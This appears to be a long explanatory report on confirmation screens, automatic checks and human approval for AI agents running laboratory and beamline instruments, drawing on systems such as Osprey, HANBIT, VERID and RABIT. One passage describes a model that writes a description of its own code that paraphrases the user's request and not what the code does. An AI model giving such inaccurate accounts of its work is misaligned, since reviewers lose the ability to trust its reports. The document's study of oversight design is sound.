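Approving a high injection limit can also change how an agent works. In 23 simulated campaigns, the same agent, using Claude Opus 5, requested wells and received the stored measurements. With a limit of eight or more injections, it always identified the best well, and it typically measured that well around its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for random selection. But in the single run with a limit of 28, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in order and reached the best one on its 21st injection. This was only one run, but a reviewer who approves a higher limit than needed, to be safe, may get a slower search.

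The physical campaign never tested the emergency stop, which blocks new submissions but lets an injection already under way finish. It also didn't include a case in which a predefined bad result paused the work until a person decided what to do. That is a serious gap for unattended operation, because the person who approves the work can't anticipate every result. The checks covered whether the agent was allowed to inject a well, but not whether the chemicals in it were dangerous.

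### The case for running unattended

Allowing half a minute for a question assumes that someone is at the screen. An agent that asks a question at 11 at night may wait until morning for the answer, so c could be 480 minutes. With the same p and h, the rule would then favour asking only if the loss exceeded 48,000 minutes, or 33 days. Letting the agent act without restriction overnight would still be unsafe. It is better for people to settle the serious questions before they leave, and for the agent to hold any new ones until morning while it continues with harmless work.

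In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to operate physical devices. The standard gives each device simple commands such as "read" and "write", plus a file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the software will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the speed and angles of a robot arm as examples of such limits. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* that the company expects the standard to cut the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes, and to allow experiments around the clock.

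Some early projects give good reasons to leave people out of individual decisions. QuEra, a quantum computing company, had an agent develop a controller for lasers that must stay at a very precise frequency. When a laser drifts, the controller recovers it 99.3 percent of the time without human help. A person can review such a controller once, and approving each correction would add little. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a reaction that copies DNA and halts it at the right moment. If it had to wait for approval, it could easily miss that moment.

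Another project shows what an agent working alone at night might get wrong. Researchers at Genentech, a biotechnology company, were measuring protein samples when foam caused errors. They had to guide Claude to recognise that the problem was physical and that no software change would fix it. Without them, the agent might have spent hours debugging correct code or used up more sample on repeats. Anthropic says that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. Its examples support unattended work where a failed attempt wastes little and the instrument can detect the failure, and the foam problem met neither condition very well.

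### Worries about too little oversight

AutoDNA's agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular biology experiment, write the instrument code and run it. The system drew objections soon after its developers described it in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) collects several of the reactions. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks said that "you set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop". Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps for human authorization and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

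In a commentary published with the paper, James Zou distinguished operational safety from biosecurity and called for proposed experiments to be screened before they run. AutoDNA already tests its code in a simulation, which might catch an error such as measuring a sample before loading it, but the simulation doesn't check whether anyone should make a particular DNA sequence.

An ordinary confirmation step doesn't help with this either. It protects people when the system misunderstands them, but someone who asks for a dangerous experiment will see what they wanted and approve it, so h in the rule is zero. The loss would also fall largely on people outside the laboratory, and minutes of instrument time are not a sensible measure of it. The reviewer therefore has to be someone other than the requester, and has to know enough to judge the biology. Turner also recommends access controls and records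 of who authorized the work.

The AutoDNA paper doesn't show that a novice could use the system to do dangerous biology. Turner points out that the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals, and that people built the laboratory, prepared the reagents and dealt with a few equipment failures. If a laboratory like this adds human authorization, the most useful place for it is probably before the first of the 11,382 operations, when a reviewer can still look at the whole experiment and the sequences it will produce.

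## What to show the person who approves

Before approving an instruction, a scientist needs to check that the system understood the request and that the command will do what the system understood. Suppose a sample is at 5 degrees and the scientist asks for a 10-degree tilt, meaning that it should end at 15. An interpretation such as "Tilt the sample from 5 degrees to 10 degrees" shows the misunderstanding even to someone who has never programmed. The code, `sam.thabs(10)`, helps that person much less, but it also needs checking because it is what will run.

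A confirmation screen should normally show both the interpretation and the code. People who see only the interpretation approve a sentence that the hardware never receives. Showing little besides code, as VISION's editable box does, excludes many of the people who know the sample best. Showing both also lets the reviewer spot a mismatch, which is a reason to stop even if they can't tell which one is wrong.

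### When the interpretation is right and the code is wrong

The easiest way to get an interpretation is to ask the model that wrote the code to describe it, but the description may not match the code. Suppose a user asks to move the sample by 1.5 millimetres. The model writes "Move the sample 1.5 millimetres from its current position" but returns `sam.xabs(1.5)`, which moves the sample to an absolute position. The user approves the command because the description matches the request.

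If the model writes the explanation of its code, it can simply paraphrase the request, whatever the code does. A user who can't read the code then confirms only that the model can repeat the request. A separate model given the code but not the request can't copy the user's words, although it may still misread a loop. It is safer to have ordinary software derive the explanation from the code.

*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes a spreadsheet system in which a language model turns the user's request into Python, and a separate program translates the Python back into numbered steps, using a fixed phrase for each operation. In one example, a journalist with a table of astronauts asks for the average mission length. The model's code divides each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in their list of missions. STS is the prefix for Space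 Shuttle flights, so the code ignores missions on Apollo and Soyuz. One translated step includes "divided by count 'STS' from column Missions", so the journalist can see the error without knowing any Python. A model describing its own code might have written "divided by the number of missions", which is the calculation she wanted, instead of the one the code performed.

The program could translate only some Python operations, and its steps were not always precise. When Liu and colleagues sent the steps back to the model as a new request, the new code gave the same output about 85 percent of the time.

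The fixed phrases can also be wrong. If a developer copied the misleading tilt phrase from VISION's manual into a translator, the screen would describe `sam.thabs(10)` as a tilt by 10 degrees. The interpretation would again match the request while the sample went to the wrong angle. Someone who knows the instrument has to check each phrase against what the hardware does, but only once.

For many instrument requests, the model can fill in named fields, such as the operation, motor, start, stop and number of points, instead of writing free-form code. Ordinary software then uses those fields to write the interpretation and make the instrument call, so both use the same numbers. The model may still put a wrong number in a field, but the reviewer will see it in the interpretation.

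For longer procedures written as Bluesky plans, the `summarize_plan` function lists the movements and readings without performing them. A user who expects ten movements can spot an eleventh in the list without working through the loop in the code. The list is less useful for a plan that chooses each movement based on the previous measurement.

### Osprey's plan-first design

Many AI agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025), in *Osprey*, argue that an agent working this way can lose track of its goal and carry early mistakes forward. It also gives people few natural points to step in before something costly happens. They designed Osprey to write a complete plan, including which steps depend on the results of others, before it used any tool.

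The user could approve, edit or reject individual steps. With approval switched on, Osprey also paused before any action with side effects and displayed the plan or code as JSON, a text format made of named fields. JSON is convenient for software, but a visiting scientist would probably want something easier to read. Users could turn on optional plan review by typing `/planning:on`.

A complete plan may still lack some important numbers. At the Advanced Light Source, a user asked Osprey's accelerator assistant to test the insertion devices, which are arrays of magnets that produce X-rays for the beamlines. The assistant had to find the largest and smallest gap each device had used in the previous three days, then move each device between those limits, stopping at 30 points to measure the size of the electron beam.

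*Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments* (2025) describes an assistant that first calculated the limits from archived data and then generated the script that moved the magnets. An operator reading the initial plan could judge the method but could not yet see how far anything would move. Because every write needs approval, the operator can check again once the script exists. The approval screen should then show the new limits prominently, because the operator has already seen the rest of the plan.

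In May 2026, Hellert, Martino and colleagues reported in *Status of Osprey* that they had since replaced Osprey's own planning software with a general-purpose coding agent, currently Claude Code. A small facility team couldn't keep up with commercial agents, which were changing within weeks. The facilities kept control of the operator interface and the safety checks, and a person still approves, modifies or rejects each action that would reach the machine.

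### Beamline 5.3.1

*Orchestrating agentic systems at ALS beamline 5.3.1 with Osprey and Bluesky* (2026) describes a narrower use of Osprey at an Advanced Light Source beamline. The model must build each experiment from predefined operations, which the developers call capabilities, and cannot send arbitrary commands to devices. One capability, `scan`, takes a list of detectors, a motor, a start, a stop and a number of steps. Another looks up X-ray absorption energies in a reference database, so the plan doesn't depend on the model generating them correctly.

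If a user asks for a scan without naming an element or a range, the system asks for the missing information. Sometimes it proposes values instead. When a user asked for a scattering measurement of a polymer film on silicon, the system suggested an angle of 0.37 degrees between the beam and the surface, along with a scan from 0.25 to 0.55 degrees in 31 steps. It presented all these values for confirmation. The scan found the best signal at about 0.45 degrees. A summary that gave only the suggested angle would have left out the scan.

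The developers also timed the preparation of an experiment on five metals. The system took about one minute, while an experienced user took about four minutes to look up the energies, choose the settings and write the Bluesky plans. The measurements took the same time either way.

This was a single comparison with one person, and it did not test whether users notice errors. Someone who approved a wrong scan without reading it would save the same three minutes. The paper also describes approval as required in some places and as something the system "can require" in another. A facility that copies the design should decide whether approval is mandatory before it lets visitors use the system.

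### A worked confirmation screen

In one of the paper's examples, a user requests a manganese XANES scan at 25 keV. XANES (X-ray absorption near-edge spectroscopy) measures how strongly a sample absorbs X-rays around an absorption edge, an energy at which absorption rises sharply. The shape of the rise gives information about the element's chemical state. Manganese has an edge at about 6.539 keV, so a scan at 25 keV would miss it. The beamline also can't produce 25 keV X-rays, since its range is 2.45 to 12 keV. The system detects the conflict, looks up the edge and proposes a corrected scan for the user to confirm.

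The paper describes this exchange but does not show the screen or the code, so the screen below is a reconstruction. The range of 30 eV on either side and the 61 points come from the user's request in the five-metal experiment. The wording, device names, exposure time, sample and starting energy are invented.

| Part of the screen | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | "Manganese XANES at 25 keV, 30 eV either side, 61 points" |
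| **Conflict** | **Manganese has no edge near 25 keV, and this beamline cannot reach 25 keV. Proposed centre: 6,539 eV. Is manganese the right element?** |
| Interpretation | Measure absorption around the manganese K edge, from 6,509 to 6,569 eV, at 61 energies 1 eV apart |
| Structured call | `scan(detectors=["fluorescence"], motor="energy", start=6509, stop=6569, steps=61)` |
| Current state | Energy 7,709 eV, sample B4 in position, shutter closed |
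| State afterwards | Energy 6,569 eV, sample B4 in the same position, 61 new readings saved |
| Cannot be undone | About 61 seconds of X-ray exposure at one spot on sample B4 |
| Choices | Approve, edit or reject |

The screen also needs to show where each value came from:

| Value | Source |
|---|---|
| Manganese | User |
| K edge | Inferred, as the only manganese edge within this beamline's range |
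| 6,539 eV | Database, replacing the user's 25 keV |
| 30 eV either side | User |
| 61 points | User |
| 1 eV spacing | Calculated from the range and number of points |
| Fluorescence detector | Default |
| 1-second exposure | Current detector setting |

The screen should show the conflict more prominently than anything else. The system assumed that the user had the right element and the wrong energy, but the element could easily be the mistake. Silver has an edge at about 25.5 keV, so the user may have been thinking of a silver sample. The corrected scan is within the beamline's limits, so a range check would accept it. If the screen showed only "6,539 eV, from database", the value would look authoritative, and the user might never remember typing 25 keV.

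Showing the spacing helps the user check the number of points. The scan covers 60 eV, so 61 points, which have 60 gaps, are 1 eV apart. If the model entered 60 points by mistake, the spacing would be 60/59, or about 1.017 eV. A model writing its own interpretation could still put "1 eV apart", but software that calculates the spacing from the call would show 1.017 eV, and most users would wonder why.

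The exposure time is easier to miss because it doesn't appear in the call. It's also missing from the paper's list of key parameters for `scan`. If a beamline's detector keeps its previous setting, the same call could expose the sample for one minute or ten, depending on what the last user chose. The confirmation screen therefore has to read the setting from the detector and include it in the estimated exposure.

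The state a scan leaves the hardware in affects the next request. A standard Bluesky `scan` leaves the motor at its last position, so the energy would stay at 6,569 eV. Someone who then asked for a scattering image "at the current energy" might expect the energy they were using before the scan.

A screen this detailed would be excessive for a small stage movement. Even for this scan, the interface could hide the ordinary sources until the user opens them. It should show from the start the conflict, the interpretation, the irreversible exposure and any inferred or default value that affects the sample.

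### Whether people find the errors

Early studies gave little reason to expect explanations alone to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues compared two groups of 12 spreadsheet users, neither of which saw the code. One group saw the steps translated from the code, while the other received general help with phrasing requests. Everyone completed all three tasks, and the groups did not differ significantly in time or number of attempts. The translated steps helped people understand what the system could do and made them feel more in control, but the experiment didn't measure how many errors they noticed.

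*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), which extends a 2023 paper by Ning and colleagues, reports another early experiment, in which 26 participants tried to repair database queries that a language model had got wrong. They correctly repaired 55 percent by editing the query directly, 56 percent with step-by-step explanations, 60 percent with a diagram and 53 percent with a chatbot. The differences were not statistically significant. Every query was wrong, so the experiment tested whether people could fix an error, which is harder than rejecting a bad command. Participants could ignore the help, and the researchers counted those attempts as direct editing, which makes the comparison less reliable.

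Half the participants still ranked the step-by-step explanations as the most useful kind of help. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) similarly found that programmers rated Python error messages rewritten by a language model as more readable and less demanding, but their performance did not match their ratings. If asked, beamline users will probably say they like the interpretation, but their answer won't tell a developer whether it helps them catch mistakes.

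#### People who see only plain language

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) is the closest match to the case of a scientist who doesn't program. The researchers asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in a language model's data analyses. The participants saw a description of the method and results but no code. The researchers had checked each description against the code, warned the participants that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to the best performers.

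No flaw was obvious to everyone, and all ten people missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. They were better at spotting wrong steps than missing ones, and nobody identified the variables the AI should have added to a sales model. A laboratory user could just as easily overlook a missing wait or a shutter that never opens, even when the screen shows an accurate interpretation.

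Layout affected how often people noticed one simple error. One task was to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this when the explanation was in paragraphs. In a second experiment, with new participants and new AI responses, eight of nine noticed it when the explanation had clearly separate steps, but only four of nine did when the researchers added two alternatives to each step. The groups were tiny, but the error closely resembles a scan that measures one temperature when the scientist asked for a range. Separate steps are easy to provide, so they seem worth using even on such limited evidence.

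#### Programmers who see the code as well

A reviewer who can read the code may still miss the error. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw short functions with assertions written by a language model and had to decide whether each assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. Some assertions had a plain-language comment.

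Participants recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49 percent of the wrong ones. For a function that returned the items two lists had in common, 92 percent of participants recognised the correct assertion, but only 10 percent rejected the wrong one. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and programming experience did not predict who did better.

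People who caught a wrong assertion took about 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. The earlier calculation of when to ask for approval assumed that reviewers notice half of all errors, which is close to this result, but allowed only half a minute per question. If a careful review takes two minutes and the error rate is still 2 percent, asking is worthwhile only when a mistake would waste more than 200 minutes. A single motor command takes less time to read than an assertion, but a page of generated Python could take much longer.

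The plain-language comments did not improve accuracy overall. People were less accurate with comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with exact comments. They judged 54 percent of assertions correctly with incomplete comments and 63 percent with no comment, although this difference was not a firm result. They were also more confident with an incomplete comment than with none. A laboratory example would be the comment "Heat the sample to 250 degrees" above code that also sets the heating rate to 30 degrees per minute. The comment is true, but a hurried reviewer may take it as complete.

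The study suggests that adding a one-sentence interpretation above the code won't make a programmer's review much more reliable. It doesn't show whether an interpretation would help someone who can't read Python, because all the participants could.

#### Connecting the words to the code

Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten programmers to think aloud while they judged assertions. The easier assertions tended to be those that people could compare with the function's description one condition at a time. Participants relied at least partly on intuition in twelve cases, and they were wrong in seven of them. A confirmation screen can make the comparison easier by putting each part of the request on its own line, with the proposed value beside it. A missing condition then leaves an empty space, which is easier to notice than an omission from a paragraph.

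Software can also link each phrase to the code it describes. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (Tian, Mai and colleagues, 2025) presents SQLsynth, a tool for people who prepare pairs of questions and database queries. It uses the grammar of the query language to break each query into steps, then a language model links the steps to words in the question. The tool highlights possible mismatches in red. With it, 12 participants made 87 percent fewer errors than by hand and 84 percent fewer than with ChatGPT.

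SQLsynth also generated queries and displayed the database's structure, so its results can't be attributed to the links alone. The participants were preparing training data and had no equipment to protect, but checking that a question and a query mean the same thing is very similar to checking an interpretation against its code. On the manganese screen, pointing at "6,509" could highlight `start=6509`, and any code without a matching phrase could appear in red. That would make an extra tip movement or an unrequested exposure much easier to notice.

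None of these experiments used a laboratory instrument. A scientist may check more carefully when the sample took six months to make, or less carefully at three in the morning. Even for databases, it is an open question whether users notice when a model produces a "quietly wrong" query, according to *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025). The paper also calls for tests with people who can't read the query, which would be particularly useful for beamlines.

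### Reviewers who cannot read the code

Kitchin developed Claude-Light, a small lamp and light sensor that students can control over the internet to practise laboratory automation. In *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs* (2025), he recommends that people inspect generated code before running it, but points out that this may require "user expertise that does not exist". Inspection also means that the code can run only when the user is available, and it becomes impractical for long programs or hundreds of calls.

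If a visiting chemist can't read Python, asking them to approve ten lines of it mostly produces a record that they clicked a button. Kitchin's alternative is to let the model call only functions that somebody has already inspected. With Beamline 5.3.1's predefined operations, staff who understand the code can check how `scan` behaves before visitors use it. Each visitor then has to check only the detectors, motor, range and number of points.

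Even when the functions have been inspected, the person approving a call still needs to see where its values came from. In one of Kitchin's examples, the user asks for a blue level of 0.3 and a red level of 0.1. Kitchin's instructions tell the model to set anything missing to zero, so the call also contains a green level of 0.0. Nothing in the call shows that the user chose only two of the three numbers. An unrequested zero is harmless for a lamp, but zero flow of cooling gas could ruin a sample.

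Some experiments won't fit the predefined functions. The insertion-device test needed a new script because physicists run such tests too rarely for anyone to have built a dedicated tool. When a visitor's request also needs a new script, the visitor can approve the interpretation and a beamline scientist can approve the code. If nobody who can read the code is available, it is probably better to wait or redesign the experiment around existing functions.

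The code should stay on the screen even for visitors who can't program. A colleague may be able to read it, and the visitor can at least compare the numbers. For the manganese scan, the interpretation and the call both contain 6,509, 6,569 and 61. If the call contained a fourth number, a visitor who knows no Python could still ask what it was for.

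## Automatic checks to run before asking a person

A person should see an action only after it has passed every automatic check, so that they don't spend attention on errors a fixed rule can find. If a visitor asks for 25 keV X-rays at a beamline with a maximum of 12 keV, software can reject the request in a fraction of a second at any hour, while a person may miss the error at three in the morning. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, Python programmers rejected only about half of the wrong assertions they saw, and took around two minutes over each one they caught.

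Good checks also reduce the number of questions worth asking. In the earlier example with invented figures, asking saved time when a mistake would waste more than 50 minutes. If automatic checks stop three-quarters of the wrong actions, the error rate falls from 2 to 0.5 percent and the threshold rises to 200 minutes. The real threshold is probably higher, because errors that get past the checks are likely to be harder for a person to notice too.

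### The order of the checks

The checks that need the least computation should run first, and the later ones depend on them. Software can't compare a missing value with a limit or simulate a function that doesn't exist.

| Check | Example of what it stops | Example of what it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Does the function exist? | `sam.tilt(10)`, if the instrument has no such command | `sam.snap(5)` when the user wanted to save the data |
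| Are the arguments complete? | A scan with no end point | A scan with the wrong end point |
| Are the values within limits? | 25 keV at a beamline that reaches 12 | The wrong element's absorption edge, if it is within range |
| Does the action fit the current state? | Moving a robot arm through a closed door | Carrying on without a vial, if the gripper has no sensor |
| Does a trial on a digital twin succeed? | An arm path that crosses a hotplate | A bubble in a pipette tip, if the twin doesn't model bubbles |

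A digital twin is a software copy of an instrument that can run commands without affecting the real one. EnvTrace uses one to score language models, but a similar trial run can also screen a command before a person sees it.

When a check fails, the software should send the reason back to the model, which can often correct the command without involving anyone. Some checks have to run on the instrument's own computer, because a check beside the agent can easily miss what other people are sending. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, the laboratory server stopped nine of the twelve refused requests before they reached the instrument. The instrument computer refused the other three, two because they conflicted with another use of the instrument and one because it would have overfilled the 20-run queue.

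### Checking the state of the laboratory

RABIT, the safety software that Wattoo and colleagues built for the Hein Lab, defines the conditions that must hold before each action runs and the changes that should follow. For example, a robot arm can enter a device only if the device's door is open. Once the arm enters, RABIT records that it is inside and blocks any command to close the door. After each action, RABIT reads the devices' status and stops the experiment if it doesn't match the expected changes.

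The rules added about 0.03 seconds to each command. A separate simulation of the arm's path took about two seconds, mainly because of its graphical display.

RABIT at first caught eight of the 16 deliberate bugs in the replica laboratory, then 12 after the developers modified it, and 13 with the simulator. The share of wrong actions it stopped therefore rose from 50 to 81 percent, with no false alarms. The higher figure overstates RABIT's ability, because the developers had already seen the bugs. RABIT initially missed collisions between two arms because their coordinates were misaligned by about 3 centimetres on average. The developers worked around this by letting only one arm move at a time or by giving each its own space.

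Somebody also has to enter the rules correctly, because a wrong position in a safety file could cause every later check to miss a collision. A Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment to RABIT, and the team needed roughly four more to debug the entries, including the minus sign mentioned earlier.

Rule-based checks also miss hazards they weren't written to catch. *LabGuard* (2026) describes software that turns written laboratory rules into checks on a robot's actions. Of the 70 unsafe cases in its stress test, 16 needed a type of check that the software didn't have, so it would have caught only 77 percent even if all its existing checks had worked perfectly.

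### Seven layers at a Korean beamline

The Korea Light Source, a synchrotron under construction, expects its first X-rays in 2029. *Virtual commissioning of the Korea Light Source Hard X-ray Nanoprobe beamline* (2026), published in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*, describes HANBIT, software that lets scientists rehearse experiments on a simulated version of one beamline. Users can type requests in Korean, English or Japanese, and each request goes through seven layers:

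1. Software looks for chemical elements, absorption edges and energies, and sorts the request into one of 12 types. Questions about the beamline go to a document search and produce no commands.
2. A language model returns function names, arguments and an explanation.
3. Software matches the names against 47 registered functions, allowing for small differences, and deletes calls to functions that don't exist. If the user asked only to change the energy, it replaces any scan with a simple energy change. If the energy will change by 1 keV or more, it adds a full realignment.
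4. If the model returned nothing, the software asks it once more.
5. Software removes actions with energies outside the beamline's range of 5 to 25 keV.
6. Domain rules check that the arguments fit the function and that the motor suits the scan. Only certain stages, for example, accept a command to return to their reference position.
7. On real hardware, software blocks three measurement functions until the user confirms that a sample is mounted and aligned.

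The user must also confirm before any motor moves.

The realignment rule accounts for an effect that visitors may not know about. Changing the energy rotates the crystals that select it, which can shift the beam, and this beam will be only about 50 nanometres wide at the sample. In one demonstration, the beamline was at 10 keV when a user asked for a scan at copper's absorption edge, 8.979 keV. Because the change was 1.021 keV, HANBIT added an alignment of the mirrors, crystals and aperture before the scan. If the beamline had started at 9.9 keV, the change would have been 0.921 keV, too small to trigger the rule.

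Layer 3 adds the alignment early enough for the later layers to check it too. But the plan now moves several parts the user never mentioned, so the confirmation screen should mark those steps as added by a rule. It should also show anything the software removed, because if a layer silently deletes the middle step of a three-step plan, the remaining two may still look reasonable. Matching approximate function names carries a similar risk, since a slightly wrong name could be matched to the wrong function.

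#### A fact the software cannot see

Layer 7 asks the user whether there is a sample in the holder, because the software has no way to tell. It makes sense to ask a person this, since they can look at the stage. The limits and domain rules can be checked without asking anyone, because the value alone is enough to show that 100 keV is out of range.

However, a user who mounted the sample an hour ago may click yes from memory without looking, and a yes doesn't show that it is the right sample. It would be better to ask for something the user has to read from the holder, such as the sample's label. A camera or barcode reader could eventually replace the question with an automatic check.

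#### What the tests found

The software chose the expected actions for 224 of the developers' 228 test requests, or 98.2 percent. Two experienced beamline scientists then judged whether the same responses would produce a correct and complete result on a real beamline. On average, they accepted 67.3 percent.

The scientists also disagreed among themselves on about a third of the responses. If a user says "set it up for Fe XAFS", a type of X-ray absorption scan on iron, one operator expects the software to enter the settings and wait, while another expects the scan to start. "Measure the map densely" could mean smaller steps or more points. Even a better model can't resolve these ambiguities from the words alone, so the software should prompt the user to clarify. HANBIT's developers are working on sensible defaults and clarifying questions.

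Disagreement between the scientists explains only part of the gap. The published percentages imply that both scientists rejected the same 36 or so responses. The automated test failed only four responses, so at least 32 of those passed it. These are the study's most important cases for designing a confirmation step, because the experiment was wrong even though the functions and format were probably fine.

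In one of the four failures, the model produced the correct action but did not set the flag requesting confirmation, even though the sample's preparation was unclear. Software with fixed rules should set that flag wherever possible, because a model that misinterprets a request may also be wrong about whether it needs review.

HANBIT's language interface works with its simulated beamline. The developers also connected the control software to three real devices: a sample stage, a beam position monitor and a fine positioning system. Most of the optics will arrive between 2027 and 2029, and user logins and permissions are only planned. The scores therefore measure how well the software chose actions, not how often it protected a sample.

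None of the seven layers runs the simulation automatically, although users can try a measurement in it first. The simulation leaves out heat distortion and surface errors in the mirrors and can't predict the absolute X-ray intensity. It is useful for rehearsing an alignment, but it can't reliably show whether a delicate sample will survive.

### VERID: a trial before every run

On a liquid-handling robot, a command that is safe in the morning may fail in the afternoon because a bottle is empty or someone has put a lid on a plate. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a digital twin that tracks such changes between runs. Google announced it in *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (Google Research, 16 October 2026).

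VERID records the position of each plate, tube and lid, the liquid in each well, and which pipette tips remain. Before a block of commands runs, the software copies this record and simulates the commands on the copy, skipping through waiting periods. It rejects a block that would draw air from an empty well, overflow a full one, run out of tips or hit something. It checks the commands again against the latest state just before sending them to the robot.

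The developers tested VERID on a real Hamilton robot with food colouring and water. In one test, an AI agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulation rejected the move. Few reviewers would notice a 0.8-millimetre difference by reading code.

The agent changed the plan to mix the liquid with seven tips, leaving the eighth dry, and then take samples in two groups of four. This fitted the trough and passed the simulation. Measurements later showed 28 to 47 percent less absorbance in the eighth channel, which looked like a faulty pipette. Further tests found that mixing had coated the inner walls of the other seven tips with dye, which added 4.9 microlitres to a 12-microlitre transfer. VERID counted the liquid it expected each tip to carry, but not this film.

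A second experiment went wrong even though the commands were physically possible. The agent tried to halve the concentration of a dye at each of 11 steps, with the pipette tips at the bottom of the wells. Dense dye stayed near the bottom, and some tips pressed against the plastic and became partly blocked. For most of the dyes, each step diluted the liquid only 1.4- to 1.5-fold. At 1.45-fold per step, 11 steps would dilute it about 60-fold instead of 2,048-fold.

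The agent suspected poor mixing, but a person found the full cause by watching side-view video and comparing it with the shape of the wells. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixing through the height of the liquid brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

These examples show that VERID can prevent a collision and help people investigate a bad result. They don't give a detection rate, because Delley and colleagues didn't run a set of known errors through VERID. The paper also describes rules against dangerous chemical combinations, but experiments with dye and water wouldn't test those rules. Screening DNA-making procedures for biological hazards is only a proposal.

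### Rules about the experiment itself

A procedure can also be wrong for the experiment, for example if the same pipette tip touches a DNA sample and then the control that should contain no DNA. The command is valid, the volumes are correct and nothing collides, so an ordinary simulator accepts the procedure.

*AEGIS* adds 22 rules for errors of this kind. The test set had 24 procedures, and 15 contained an error, including two official tutorials that everyone had assumed were correct. Simple pattern matching missed five of the 15. A language model with the written rules caught all of them, and the best models raised only one false alarm. Without the rules, the models still caught every error but rejected more correct procedures. GPT-4o, an older model, rejected eight of the nine correct ones.

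A language model checking against written rules is a useful extra screen before human review, but it shouldn't replace the hard limits, because it isn't a fixed automatic check and could miss errors that none of the 22 rules covers. The rules mattered more than the choice of model, which suggests that a laboratory should start by writing down what its experienced staff already look for.

### What Safe-SDL proposes

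*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a general design for combining limits, simulation and control. A laboratory would first define the conditions under which the AI may work, such as maximum temperatures, areas a robot must avoid and chemicals that must not mix. For each action, the system would then follow a fixed sequence: create the request, lock the equipment, simulate the action, check the simulated result against the limits, carry out the action, and confirm the final state with sensors. This confirmation is not a person's approval of the action.

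A separate controller would keep checking while the action runs. Its rule, called a control barrier function, limits how quickly the system can approach a boundary. For a simple heater, it could be:

maximum heating rate = γ × (temperature limit − current temperature)

Here γ is a constant that the designer chooses. With a limit of 260 degrees and γ set to 0.5 per minute, the heater could warm at up to 30 degrees per minute at 200 degrees, but only 5 at 250 and zero at 260. If the AI's instruction was to warm at 30 degrees per minute throughout, the controller would not change the rate until the heater reached 200 degrees, and would then reduce it by as little as necessary.

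This protects the heater, but the sample would warm more slowly near the top than planned, which may change the result. The trial run should include the controller's corrections so that the reviewer sees the heating curve that will occur.

The main example in Safe-SDL is a chemical reaction in which the AI proposes adding all the catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a dangerous rise to 300 degrees, the software rejects the plan, and the AI then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. For now, Safe-SDL is better evidence of what to build than of how well it works, because it gives no detection rate for the complete design and leaves empirical results from its use to future versions. Some existing systems do use parts of the design.

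### What still passes every check

Even a complete set of checks will pass a permitted action that isn't the one the user wanted. In another HANBIT demonstration, a user typed "simens star, 10 keV" to scan a simulated test pattern made mostly of gold. The software corrected the spelling and ran a valid scan. But gold needs at least 11.92 keV to emit the X-rays the scan was recording, so the maps showed only chromium and silicon. A user who wanted to see the gold would have had to notice that the energy was too low before approving the scan.

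The first scan also used a grid of 21 by 21 points, which was too coarse to show the pattern's spokes, so the user asked for 101 by 101. A simulated scan can be repeated freely, but on a real sample the finer scan would mean about 23 times as many exposures, on top of the wasted first attempt. Every value was within the limits both times, and the software had no rule to check whether the scan would show what the user wanted to see.

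The reviewer's main job is therefore to compare the proposed action with the purpose of the experiment. The person who made the request is usually best placed to do this, since even experts may disagree about what "set it up" means. The reviewer shouldn't have to check that the function exists or recalculate the width of eight pipette tips.

Simulation also misses errors caused by physics the simulator leaves out, such as dye clinging to the inside of a tip. An experienced operator may recognise a risky technique, but it would be unfair to expect a visitor to predict a 4.9-microlitre error from a list of commands. Cameras can catch some of these failures once the run has started. In recorded tests, the camera system in *AEGIS* found 23 of 36 deliberate pipetting failures but also flagged six of ten normal wells. In live tests with water, it caught none of five partial dispenses at its standard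 setting.

For a new procedure, a short trial with dye is often more informative than another approval screen. If the trial dilutes the dye 1.45-fold per step instead of twofold, the reviewer has a measurement that justifies rejecting the plan before it runs on the real sample.

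## Making sure that what was approved is what runs

A scientist can approve the right command and still ruin a sample if something changes between the approval and the hardware's movement. That gap may last a fraction of a second, or several hours if the plan waits in a queue.

The code may change after approval. If the software saves only the approved interpretation and asks the model to write the code again at run time, the new code may differ from what was shown on the screen. The text of the code can also stay the same while its effect changes. Editing the function behind `sam.measure(5)` changes what that line does, even where it has already been approved.

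An approval can also lead to more runs than the reviewer intended. If the network fails after the beamline receives a command but before it replies, the interface may send the command again. The command may also go to the wrong place, such as a terminal connected to a different instrument. The most common problem is probably that somebody else has moved the equipment.

### A relative move from the wrong position

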